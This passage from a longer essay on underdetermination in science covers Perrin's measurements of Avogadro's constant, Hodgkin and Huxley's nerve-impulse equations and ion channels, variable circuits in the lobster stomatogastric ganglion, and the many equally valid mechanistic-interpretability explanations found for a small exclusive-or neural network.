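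Perrin's own favourite method used the way that grains thin out with height. Air is thinner on a mountain because weight pulls molecules down while their motion spreads them out again. Perrin assumed that a grain in water behaves like one enormous molecule, with the same average kinetic energy as a real one. In that case

ln(c₀/c) = Awh / (RT)

where c₀ is the concentration of grains at one level, c is the concentration at a height h above it, and w is the weight of a grain minus the weight of the water that it displaces. In one series, with grains of a yellow resin called gamboge, there were 100 grains at the lowest level for every 12 at a level 0.09 millimetres higher. Each grain had a net weight of about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons. At 20°C this gives an A of about 7.1 × 10²³.

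Radium gives a completely different route. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had counted the particles that radium shoots out, and found 3.4 × 10¹⁰ a second from each gram. Half of any piece of radium breaks up in 2,000 years, by the estimate of the time, which means that a fraction of 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ breaks up each second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 3.1 × 10²¹ atoms in a gram. A mole of radium is 226.5 grams, so A is about 7.1 × 10²³ again. (The modern half-life is 1,600 years and the modern count is a little higher, which together bring the answer down to 6.0 × 10²³.)

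Perrin collected the results in a table. These are most of them:

| Phenomenon | A, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6 |
| Grains thinning out with height | 7.05 |
| Distance that grains wander | 7.15 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Charged droplets | 6 to 9 |
| Charged dust | 6.4 |
| Radium: charge of the particles | 6.2 |
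| Radium: rate of decay | 7.05 |
| Radium: helium produced | 7.1 |
| Infrared light from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

Perrin thought the most probable value of Avogadro's constant was 7.05 × 10²³, about 17% higher than today's accepted figure of 6.02 × 10²³. He wrote that it would now be difficult to defend hostility to molecules with reasonable arguments. Ostwald agreed, and *Perrin's Experiment Handed Ostwald 'Avogadro's Constant'* (2020) attributes his change of mind to Perrin's experiments, but Duhem never accepted molecules.

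The agreement is impressive, but the twelve rows are not fully independent, and the sky measurement is so imprecise that it could have given almost any value between 3 and 15. All three radium values depend on the same count of particles, so a count 10% too high would make all three 10% too high. The first two grain methods both depend on the grain's radius. Even so, an error in counting flashes from radium can't affect the height of resin grains in water, so it would be a strange coincidence for those two methods to agree if there were no molecules to count.

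Perrin also tested some of the assumptions behind his numbers. When critics questioned whether Stokes's law, the usual formula for the drag on a falling ball, still held for such tiny grains, he checked it by experiment. This is a practical answer to Duhem, because although an experimenter can't test a hypothesis in isolation, he can often test one of the assumptions that accompany it in a separate experiment.

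Another reason for caution is that people look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the others. Einstein also estimated A from how much dissolved sugar thickens water, using a formula with a coefficient that he had calculated as 1. According to The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Jacques Bancelin measured the coefficient as 3.9. Einstein checked his calculation, found nothing wrong and asked his student Ludwig Hopf to check it again. Hopf found an error. Correcting it changed the coefficient to 2.5 and raised Einstein's value for A from 4.15 to 6.56 × 10²³, much closer to the rest. The error was real, and Bancelin's later measurements came down to 2.9. But if the original value for A had matched the others, probably nobody would have looked for the error.

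### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

Van Fraassen has long argued that scientists can accept a theory without believing in its unobservable parts. For him, accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because a traveller could go there and see them, but he counts electrons as unobservable. Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, stresses that van Fraassen denies only that science requires belief in unobservable things, not that they exist or that it can be rational to believe in them.

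Perrin's work looks like a difficult case for this view, but van Fraassen reads it differently. He holds that there must be some way to measure each quantity in a good theory, with the theory's own help if necessary, and that different ways of measuring the same quantity must agree. For decades the theory of gases met neither demand, since nobody could determine the number or mass of the molecules, and the specific heats gave contradictory answers. Perrin supplied the missing measurements. On this reading, he assumed from the start that molecules exist rather than proving it, and his models used hard elastic spheres, which physicists already knew to be inaccurate.

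Using a theory to test itself needn't be circular if the theory could fail the test. In the gas law, pV/T is constant for a fixed amount of gas. Suppose nobody knows the constant. If the pressure is 2, the volume 3 and the temperature 30, then pV/T is 0.2. If a second measurement gives 3, 1 and 15, it is 0.2 again, as the law requires. If the second temperature had been 11, pV/T would have been 0.27, and the law would have failed. Van Fraassen takes the requirement that such a failure be possible from the philosopher Clark Glymour.

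Perrin himself made a point that helps van Fraassen. Combining the equations from any two of his methods eliminates A and leaves a relation between measurable things, such as the infrared glow of a hot body and the thinning out of grains in water. Someone who doesn't believe in molecules could write down and use all these relations.

This describes Perrin's work well, but it doesn't explain why the numbers agree. Someone who believes in molecules can explain why a glowing furnace and a drop of resin in water yield numbers that agree. Van Fraassen can answer that science doesn't have to explain every regularity, and no experiment will settle whether he is right. But his position isn't much more cautious than belief in molecules. A theory is empirically adequate only if it is right about every observable event in the history of the universe, including those nobody ever observes, so accepting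 a theory as empirically adequate also goes far beyond the evidence. Hricko would limit empirical adequacy to what people actually observe at some time, and treat it as one of several aims of science. *Constructive empiricism* objects instead that van Fraassen urged people to accept theories as empirically adequate but gave them no guide to which theories deserve it.

### How long rivals stay equivalent

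In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that when two theories fit the same observations, the match is only temporary. New instruments change what people can observe. And, as Duhem said, a theory yields predictions only with the help of other assumptions, so new assumptions yield new predictions. Physicists could not distinguish Newton's particles from moving molecules by measuring pressure and temperature, but they could once they were able to connect the motion of molecules with friction.

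They added that two theories with the same observable consequences may still differ in how well the evidence supports them. Evidence can support a theory indirectly. For example, the movement of grains in water is not direct evidence about gases, but it supports the wider claim that all matter consists of moving molecules, which in turn supports the kinetic theory of gases. It gives no such support to Newton's theory, in which gas particles are at rest.

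The argument works well for gases but is weaker as a general guarantee, because some equivalences get stronger with time. Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whether the whole solar system is at rest or drifting through space at a constant speed. In the nineteenth century, new assumptions about light seemed to offer a way to measure the drift. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried in 1887 and found nothing, and Einstein's theory of relativity then implied that no experiment could detect it. Even when an equivalence breaks down, nobody can know in advance how long that will take, and Newton's rival lasted for well over a century.

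### Theories that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong rivals. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he worries about serious theories that fit the evidence just as well but that nobody has yet imagined, rather than artificial alternatives that philosophers construct to match an existing theory. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its competitors, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Ranking the hypotheses by probability, as with Wolf's dice, can't identify one that nobody has proposed.

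He argues from history. Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a mechanism of heredity in the nineteenth century, and each failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported equally well and that later biologists took seriously. If able scientists have repeatedly missed such alternatives, today's scientists probably do too, at least when they theorise about things far from ordinary experience.

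The history of gas theory partly supports him. In 1860 physicists could choose between molecules that obeyed Newton's mechanics and no molecules at all. Nobody had conceived of molecules that obey quantum mechanics, which eventually gave the right specific heats. Anyone who believed every detail of Maxwell's theory would have been wrong about how molecules store energy and how they collide.

Sherrilyn Roush has argued that a more modest claim avoids the problem. If the hypothesis is only that matter consists of separate particles in constant random motion, then Perrin may have tested it against every alternative at once, including those no one had imagined. Stanford (2009) replied that scientists have been wrong before about which alternatives remained possible, and that a list that looks complete may include only the alternatives they can conceive.

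He is right that nobody can prove such a list complete, but Perrin did more than eliminate rivals. A theory without molecules that nobody has thought of yet would still have to explain why resin grains, radium and charged dust all give nearly the same number, and the easiest way to do that is to include something that comes in about 6 × 10²³ pieces per mole. Physicists kept that number even after quantum mechanics changed almost everything else they believed about molecules.

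## The nerve impulse: equations that fitted before the mechanism was known

Physicists accepted molecules after unrelated experiments gave nearly the same count of them. Physiologists had no such evidence in 1952 about the parts that carry a nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, nevertheless gave equations that reproduced the impulse in a squid's nerve fibre and predicted its speed to within about 11%. They warned that this success was no reason to believe in the mechanism they had in mind when they wrote the equations. Later experiments examined the membrane itself and showed which parts of that mechanism were right.

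### Holding the voltage still

A nerve fibre is a thin tube of salty fluid with a membrane around it. The fluid inside has more potassium and less sodium than the fluid outside, and at rest its voltage is about 65 millivolts lower. During an impulse the inside briefly becomes positive, and this change travels along the fibre.

The impulse is hard to analyse from a recording of it travelling freely, because the voltage and the current keep changing each other. If the inside of the nerve fibre becomes less negative, the membrane lets in sodium ions, whose positive charge makes the inside less negative still.

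An apparatus called the voltage clamp breaks this circular dependence. The experimenter threads a wire along the inside of the squid's giant axon, a fibre about half a millimetre wide, and connects it to an amplifier that supplies whatever current will hold the voltage at a chosen value. The membrane acts as a capacitor, so it takes no charging current once the voltage is steady. The amplifier's current then equals the current that ions carry through the membrane.

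When Hodgkin and Huxley suddenly made the inside of the fibre less negative, current flowed briefly inwards and then outwards. They replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, which can't get through the membrane, and the inward current vanished. The current that remained was mainly potassium leaving the fibre, and they subtracted it from the original current to get the sodium current. Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini (2025) recount in *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* that the two men made all the recordings they needed in about a month in the summer of 1949, after a long time working out what to measure.

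### Why n⁴ and m³h

Their equation for the current I through a patch of membrane has four terms:

I = CV′ + Gₖn⁴(V − Vₖ) + Gₛm³h(V − Vₛ) + Gₗ(V − Vₗ)

V is the voltage across the membrane, V′ is its rate of change and C is the membrane's capacitance. The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The next two are the potassium and sodium currents, and the last is a small leak current carried by other ions. Each G is a maximum conductance (the reciprocal of resistance). Vₖ, Vₛ and Vₗ are the voltages at which the potassium, sodium and leak currents change direction.

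The remaining symbols, n, m and h, are numbers between 0 and 1 that change with time. The rule for n is

n′ = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend only on the voltage. The rules for m and h have the same form, with their own α and β.

The equations use the fourth power of n because it fits the shape of the measured potassium conductance curve. When the inside of the nerve fibre became less negative, the conductance barely changed at first and then rose. When the voltage returned to its resting value, the conductance began to fall at once. n starts to change immediately in both directions, but n⁴ is slow to rise and quick to fall, like the conductance. Suppose n rises from 0 towards 1 as 1 − e⁻ᵗ, with t in milliseconds. After a tenth of a millisecond, n is about 0.095, but n⁴ is less than 0.0001. If n instead falls from 1 as e⁻ᵗ, n⁴ loses a third of its value in the same time.

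A fifth or sixth power might have matched the initial delay better. Hodgkin and Huxley stopped at four because they did not think the improvement "worth the additional complication".

The sodium conductance also rises after a delay, but then falls even if the voltage stays constant. Hodgkin and Huxley used m³ for the rise and h for the fall. They could have used a single variable with a more complicated equation, but two variables were easier to apply to the data.

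The powers suggest a physical mechanism. Suppose potassium can cross the membrane at a given spot only when four particles are in the right position, and each is there with probability n, independently of the others. Then all four are in position with probability n⁴. At rest, n is about 0.32, so about 1% of the spots are open. When the inside is 109 millivolts above its resting voltage, n is 0.96 and 85% are open. For sodium to cross, three particles must be in position and a particle of another kind must not be blocking the way.

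### What the equations predicted

Everything in the equations so far came from clamped membranes. Hodgkin and Huxley then calculated what the membrane would do with the clamp off, without adjusting anything to fit the result. For a travelling impulse, they had to try different speeds until the calculated voltage returned to rest instead of running off towards plus or minus infinity.

| Property | Calculated | Measured |
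|---|---|---|
| Speed of the impulse at 18.5°C | 18.8 m/s | 21.2 m/s |
| Smallest voltage change that sets off an impulse at 6°C | about 6 mV | about 8 mV |
| Peak conductance of a square centimetre of membrane | 0.031 to 0.053 siemens | 0.040 siemens |

The calculated impulse was a swing of roughly 100 millivolts with about the right shape and duration. The equations also reproduced the short period after an impulse when the fibre can't fire again, and the odd fact that a fibre may fire when a steady inward current stops. The calculated peak was a little too sharp because the potassium conductance rose too early, a result of stopping at the fourth power. There was also a small hump on the way down. Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for one error, which was that too much potassium crossed the membrane with each calculated impulse.

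This is much better evidence than a good fit to the clamp recordings would have been. But the impulse depends only on the total conductance at each moment, so any other equations that give the same conductances give the same impulse, whatever mechanism produces them. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that equations of a very different form could no doubt have described the clamp data equally well and would probably have predicted the fibre's behaviour equally well, and that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They did consider it established that fairly simple voltage-driven changes in the membrane's permeability are enough to produce the impulse.

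### Clues about the parts

The recordings could still exclude some mechanisms. Hodgkin and Huxley had started with the idea that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a carrier, a fat-soluble molecule with a large negative charge. If so, a change in voltage would first pull the carriers inwards, and the carriers would bring in sodium only later. An outward current should therefore come before the inward one. They found no sign of an outward current large enough to fit this idea. That excluded their version of the carrier idea, but another kind of carrier might not produce the outward current.

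They also got a clue from how steeply the conductance depends on voltage. Over part of the range, making the inside 4 millivolts less negative multiplied the sodium conductance by e, or about 2.7. Because heat keeps jostling a charged particle, it takes about 25 millivolts to change the odds that a particle with one unit of charge is on one side of the membrane rather than the other by that factor. Dividing 25 by 4 gives about 6, so whatever opens the path for sodium must behave as if it had about six units of charge.

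If moving charges open the sodium paths, their movement should produce a small current separate from the one carried by sodium. Hodgkin and Huxley saw no such current, and estimated that it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the maximum sodium current. The idea of moving charges therefore made a testable prediction, even though their equations fitted too many mechanisms to support any one of them.

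### Opening up the membrane

Biologists now know that ions cross the membrane through channels, proteins with a pore that opens and closes. In the 1950s many favored carriers instead. Catacuzzeno and colleagues note that the word "channel" appears nowhere in the 1952 papers. At a 1966 meeting, a session chair tried to ban the word. He gave in to two young supporters of pores, Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille, on the condition that the word "did not imply any mechanism".

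Poisons gave some of the earliest evidence that sodium and potassium take separate paths. Tetrodotoxin, from certain fish, stops the sodium current and leaves the potassium current alone, while tetraethylammonium does the opposite. This would be hard to explain if a single path let sodium through first and potassium afterwards. Hille tested which other ions could use the sodium path and found that size alone did not determine which ones got through. Hydroxyguanidinium, which is large, passed through, but the smaller methylammonium did not. He concluded that ions must touch the walls of a narrow pore as they pass through it.

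Armstrong put a longer relative of tetraethylammonium inside the squid's axon. The potassium current began normally and then died away, as it would if the molecule drifted into an open pore and got stuck. Extra potassium outside the axon cleared the blockage faster, presumably because incoming ions pushed the molecule out again. This is much easier to explain if potassium crosses the membrane through a pore than if a carrier molecule takes it across.

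In 1973 Martin Schneider and Knox Chandler, and separately Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla, recorded the small current from the moving charges, now called the gating current. It was about 2% of the peak sodium current, within the limit that Hodgkin and Huxley had set twenty years earlier.

Three years later Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann pressed a fine glass pipette against a frog's muscle to enclose a tiny patch of membrane. The current through the patch jumped in steps as single channels opened and shut. An open channel can pass millions of ions a second, far more than anyone would expect from a carrier that has to go back and forth. These channels open in response to a chemical, not voltage, so the recordings were only indirect evidence about the squid's axon. But other researchers had estimated the conductance of a single sodium channel from the random flicker in the total current, and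 direct recordings later gave nearly the same value. As with Avogadro's number, the agreement would be hard to explain if there were no channels.

Biologists then worked out how the proteins are built. The sodium channel is one long chain of more than 1,800 amino acids that folds into four similar domains. Each domain has a segment with a row of positive charges, and this segment moves outwards when the inside of the cell becomes less negative. Potassium channels have four separate subunits instead. The review *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* recounts that Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised one in 1998. Its four subunits are identical and surround a central pore. This channel came from a bacterium and has no voltage-sensing segments, so the evidence for those came from other potassium channels.

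| Picture in 1952 | Later findings |
|---|---|
| Sodium and potassium have separate paths | They have separate channels |
| Charged parts of the membrane move to open a path | Charged segments of the channel protein do this |
| About six units of charge move for each sodium path | The total is at least ten |
| Four independent particles open a potassium path | There are four subunits with a sensor each, but they do not act quite independently |
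| Three particles open a sodium path | There are four domains with a sensor each |
| Voltage moves a separate particle that blocks the sodium path | A loop of the same protein blocks the pore, mostly after the sensors have moved |

The history doesn't support the claim that n⁴ revealed the potassium channel's four subunits decades before anybody saw them, because the match was partly luck. Hodgkin and Huxley admitted that an exponent of five or six might have fitted better, and the same procedure gave them an exponent of three for sodium, whose channel has four domains.

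Some researchers doubt that even the modern account of the impulse is complete. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* points out that the 1952 model treats the impulse as purely electrical. A real fibre also swells very slightly as the impulse passes, and it gives out a little heat, then reabsorbs most of it. One rival theory treats the impulse as a mechanical wave in the membrane, with the voltage as a side effect. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* argues that incompatible approaches like these can jointly improve understanding. The swelling and the heat need an explanation, but a theory that gives channels no role has trouble explaining why tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels, stops the impulse.

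### Did the 1952 model explain the impulse?

Philosophers disagree about what the equations achieved before anyone knew about channels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a movement that began in the late twentieth century and puts mechanisms at the centre of scientific explanation. Carl Craver, one of its members, argued in a series of works from 2006 that a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that it describes the mechanism responsible.

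Craver distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe parts that could produce the behaviour, from how-actually models, which describe the parts that really do. The four-particle story was a how-possibly model in 1952. In his view, the equations for n, m and h alone summarised how the conductances change but did not explain why.

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned this into a requirement. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the real mechanism, and the mathematical relations between them must correspond to causal relations. Much of the 1952 model meets this requirement, because V is a real voltage, C is a real capacitance, and sodium and potassium ions carry the two main currents. But nobody in 1952 knew what n stood for. Craver could also quote Hodgkin and Huxley, who thought that quite different equations might have worked just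 as well.

Arnon Levy replied in 2014, in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, that leaving out the molecules was deliberate and did not weaken the explanation. The current through a membrane is the sum of a huge number of tiny events. It depends on what proportion of the paths are open, not on which ones or how each one opens. So a model that keeps only that proportion can explain how the whole membrane behaves, much as an average over molecules explains the pressure of a gas.

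Marcel Weber had defended the model differently, arguing that most of the explanation comes from physical laws, because they determine how ions move when voltages and concentrations differ. Craver answered that these laws hold for every membrane, including those that never produce an impulse, so the explanation has to come from facts about the parts of the nerve cell's membrane.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Craver later wrote, with Kaplan, that only details relevant to the phenomenon count, not every detail. Which details are relevant depends on the question, as it did with the gas law and the balloon. If a dose of tetrodotoxin blocks half the sodium channels, we can halve Gₛ in the equations and calculate how much slower the impulse will be, without knowing what a channel is. Replacing three particular amino acids in the sodium channel, however, stops it from shutting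 itself off. The equations can record this change by holding h at 1, but only a model of the protein gives a reason to expect it from replacing those three amino acids rather than others.

The dispute matters for deciding when a problem is solved. If Levy is right, physiologists had explained the impulse by 1952 and the search for channels addressed a different question, whereas Craver's view implies that the explanation lacked a central part that took decades to find. Levy has the better case about the impulse as a whole, because the claim that sodium carries the inward current was about the hidden mechanism, and the choline experiment could have refuted it. Craver is more persuasive about the conductances, since n could have stood for almost anything. Hodgkin and Huxley had made the same distinction themselves.

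### One rhythm from many circuits

Hodgkin and Huxley claimed only that their 1952 equations described an isolated giant axon from a squid, and expected that other nerves would need very different numbers. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, hold that biologists generally model a mechanism in a particular example, then generalise by studying how other examples resemble it and vary. The variation can be large even among healthy animals of one species that behave in much the same way.

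The best-studied case is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of cell fire bursts in a fixed order, about once every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. The cells inhibit one another through connections called synapses. Biologists know which cells connect to which. The open question was how precisely an animal must set the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells.

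Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tried to answer that question by brute force. They simplified the circuit to three model cells connected by seven synapses. Each cell had eight kinds of membrane conductance. They had five versions of two of the cells and six of the third, which makes 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could each have one of five strengths and the other three could each have one of six, which makes 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. They simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

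About 4 million of these circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They counted a simulated rhythm as realistic only if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

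The circuits that passed had very little in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the tested range, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed while the signal lasted. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, all the conductances that Prinz and colleagues plotted differed by a factor of at least three. Hundreds of circuits matched a chosen rhythm to within 10% on all 15 features, and even among these, most of the synapses varied over the whole range.

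The seventh synapse was an exception. Its strength was above 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits, although the researchers had tested values up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real animals. So the rhythm narrows down the strength of one synapse but leaves the others nearly unconstrained.

The exact figure of 2.2% matters little because it depends on which strengths the researchers chose to test. The model also leaves out two kinds of cell and simplifies the rest. The result is convincing because real animals vary in the same way. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Eve Marder measured three potassium currents in the same identifiable cell in different crabs, and found that each current varied two- to fourfold between crabs.

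This makes the problem different from the one with the sealed electrical box. A sealed box contains the chain, the ladder or the fork, and anyone who names the wrong one is wrong. Among lobsters, several incompatible models can all be right, each about a different animal. (Artificial neural networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task.)

Averaging over animals can therefore be a mistake. Suppose a circuit works whenever the product of two strengths is 16. One animal has strengths of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. The averages are 5 and 5, which give a product of 25, so a model built from them would fail even though both animals are healthy. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002 that averaging can fail in this way for a realistic model of a single nerve cell.

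Prinz and colleagues suggest that animals regulate the rhythm more tightly than they regulate any of its ingredients. Cells are known to adjust some conductances when others change, which is probably also why some mutations in channel genes have little visible effect. If so, healthy lobsters share a way of tuning the circuit, and a general explanation of the rhythm would have to describe that tuning, not just one set of strengths.

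### Heat, random changes and energy

Circuits that behave alike in comfortable conditions may behave differently under stress. Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues warmed the ganglion of crabs from 7°C to 23°C and reported in 2010 that the rhythm became about four times as fast, while each kind of cell kept almost exactly the same place in the cycle. When they raised the temperature further in later experiments, the rhythm broke down in different ways in different animals, as one would expect if the circuits had been different all along. Heating a ganglion thus serves partly the same purpose as cutting a resistor in the sealed box. It can show that two circuits differ, but not exactly how.

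Researchers can use simulations to test disturbances that would be very hard to arrange in a living crab. In 2025, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* described 100 model circuits with similar rhythms and widely different conductances. The researchers changed the conductances at random, by up to 100%, and checked how often the rhythm survived. Some models were much more fragile than others, but all 100 tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the membrane conductances of their cells. Each model has 27 membrane conductances and only seven synapses, so the number of simultaneous changes may account for some of the difference. Still, the result holds for every model, which suggests that researchers who can't find out which circuit an animal has may be able to find statements that are true of all the candidates.

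Another way to narrow the candidates is to add a criterion, such as energy use. This is less arbitrary for an animal than total resistance was for the electrical box, because nerve cells use a lot of energy and evolution would be expected to reduce waste. In 2022 a group of neuroscientists calculated the energy use of model circuits that matched recordings from a crab. Circuits with similar rhythms could use very different amounts of energy. Keeping only the efficient ones narrowed the range of possible conductances, but it was still wide. The group also found that circuits that cope well with changes in temperature don't necessarily need more energy.

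Background knowledge therefore helps, but it doesn't identify a single circuit. A particular crab's circuit may also be inefficient, since an animal that wastes some energy may still do well if it finds enough food.

Finding the candidate circuits now takes much less computation. The model has 31 adjustable quantities, eight for each of the three cells and one for each synapse. Even with only five values for each, there would be about 5 × 10²¹ circuits, too many to test. Researchers instead train a neural network on a sample of simulations to estimate how probable each combination is, given a recording. An earlier version of this method needed 18 million simulations. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reduces that number substantially by using a network that has already learned to make predictions from tables of data. The result is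 still a range of possible circuits, because the recording doesn't contain enough information to identify a single one.

The spread also appears in much simpler models, so the many conductances in detailed models are not its only source. In 2026, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reported on model circuits with 15 adjustable quantities. The researchers kept only circuits whose bursts began and ended in the same order and with similar timing. Seven of the 15 quantities still varied over more than 94% of their allowed range.

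## A tiny neural network that fits more than 45,000 explanations

Anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can read the strength of every connection in it, which nobody can do for a lobster's ganglion. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with 0. The unit then passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs. Researchers can read every weight, record every activation, change any of them and rerun the network as often as they like. Mechanistic interpretability research uses this access to recover the algorithm a trained network carries out.

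The sealed electrical box allowed rival circuits because nobody could look inside it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether full access to a system rules out rival explanations. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network is small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

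An explanation of this sort consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where each step happens. Researchers can look for either part first.

### Finding the place first

One strategy starts by looking for a sub-network that does the job alone. Researchers call such a sub-network a circuit. The test works like this:

1. Choose some units and connections that link the inputs to the output, and delete everything else.
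2. Run what is left as a network in its own right.
3. Count how often its answer differs from the full network's. This share is the circuit error.

Méloux and colleagues tried every possible sub-network and found 85 with a circuit error of zero.

The next step is to interpret each unit, here as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The researcher picks a boundary and labels activations above it 1 and those below it 0. Applying a unit's gate to the labels of the units before it must always give that unit's own label.

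The same unit can be read as different logic gates, depending on where the boundary between off and on is set. In another trained exclusive-or network, one unit's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1. A boundary at 0.321 makes the unit a NOR gate, on only when both inputs are 0, while a boundary at −0.003 makes it a NAND gate, off only when both inputs are 1. A neighbouring unit behaves in much the same way. One of the two must be read as the NOR gate and the other as the NAND gate, but either assignment works. Together with similar choices in later layers, this gives 24 consistent readings of a single sub-network.

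The original network's 85 sub-networks had 535.8 readings each on average, or about 45,500 in total. The total is this high partly because each reading has to describe the units as logic gates. The unit in the example has three levels of activation, and someone who could describe it as counting the 1s would not have to choose between NOR and NAND.

### Starting with the algorithm

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then search for units that correspond to its intermediate steps. For example, here are two possible algorithms for computing exclusive-or from inputs A and B. "Exclude-both" checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. "Split-cases" checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either condition holds.

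A network with four hidden units is enough to compare them by hand. The first layer has two units:

x = A + 2B

y = B − A, or 0 if that is negative

The second layer also has two:

p = 1 if x + 2y is more than 0.5, otherwise 0

q = 1 if x − 2y is less than 1.5, otherwise 0

The output is 1 if p and q are both 1.

| A | B | x | y | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
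| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who favours exclude-both can point to the second layer, where p is 1 when at least one input is 1, and q is 1 unless both are 1. Someone who favours split-cases can point to the first layer, where x is 1 only when A alone is 1, and y is 1 only when B alone is 1.

The standard test is an interchange intervention, which transplants an activation from one run of the network into another. To test whether x carries "only A":

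1. Run the network on A = 1, B = 0 and record x, which is 1.
2. Run it on A = 1, B = 1, where x would normally be 3, but overwrite x with the recorded 1. Now p and q are both 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1.
3. Do the same to the algorithm. Take "only A" from the first run (true) and "only B" from the second (false). Split-cases answers 1, so the network and the algorithm agree.

Interchange accuracy is the share of all such transplants on which they agree. Four possible inputs give 16 pairs of runs for each step of an algorithm. Split-cases scores 16 out of 16 for both x and y, and exclude-both does the same for p and q. So we can't use this test to choose between the two algorithms, even though we know every weight in the network.

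Each explanation describes only half of the hidden units, so they aren't rivals in quite the way the chain and the ladder were. Changing x from 0 to 3 while y is 0 flips both p and q but leaves the output at 0. Split-cases treats those two values of x as the same, so it can't explain the flips. The interchange test doesn't detect this because it measures only the output.

Méloux and colleagues searched their trained network for just two candidate algorithms. They found 159 perfect placements, with some for each algorithm.

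### Bigger networks and more tasks

They then repeated the search on many networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. These are the median numbers of explanations:

| Units in each hidden layer | Readings of sub-networks | Placements of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The medians leave out networks where a search found nothing, so they may be too high. But the search for sub-networks skipped the largest ones to save time, so the true number of readings is higher.

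Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had fewer units available for each gate. The number fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no significant change after that. Better training reduced the number of explanations only a little. Even untrained networks that computed a gate by chance had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also tried a more practical task, training a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They separated out its last few layers and found 3,209 perfect sub-networks in them. Any working sub-network in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so if the whole classifier has any perfect sub-networks, it has at least 3,209. This is limited evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched has only three units in each hidden layer, like the exclusive-or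 network.

### Is the count inflated?

Some of these explanations differ only in wording. In the second exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas, and only four had any perfect placement. One was "at least one, and not both". Another was "not (both or neither)", which means the same thing, and its placements use the same units with on and off swapped. The other two are a similar pair that compute exclusive-or and then combine it with "at least one" again, which doesn't change the result. The four formulas have twelve placements in total, but only six after removing duplicates. In all six, the same unit detects that both inputs are 1.

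So the 56 candidates amounted to two distinct formulas, one of which includes a step that does nothing. Transplanting activations ruled out far more explanations than searching for sub-networks did, and the figure of 45,000 comes from the sub-network search, the weaker test.

Sub-networks can also overlap heavily, and in language models many of them seem to do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later sees A B C and has to continue with D. They tested five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights on several types of sequence, ranging from common words to rare ones. They ran an automatic search three times for each model and type of sequence, which gave 75 sub-networks. These looked different, and the ones for rare words were larger, but connections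 picked for one type of sequence also helped with the others. In every model above the smallest size, a core of connections shared by most types of sequence kept at least 99% of the sub-networks' performance.

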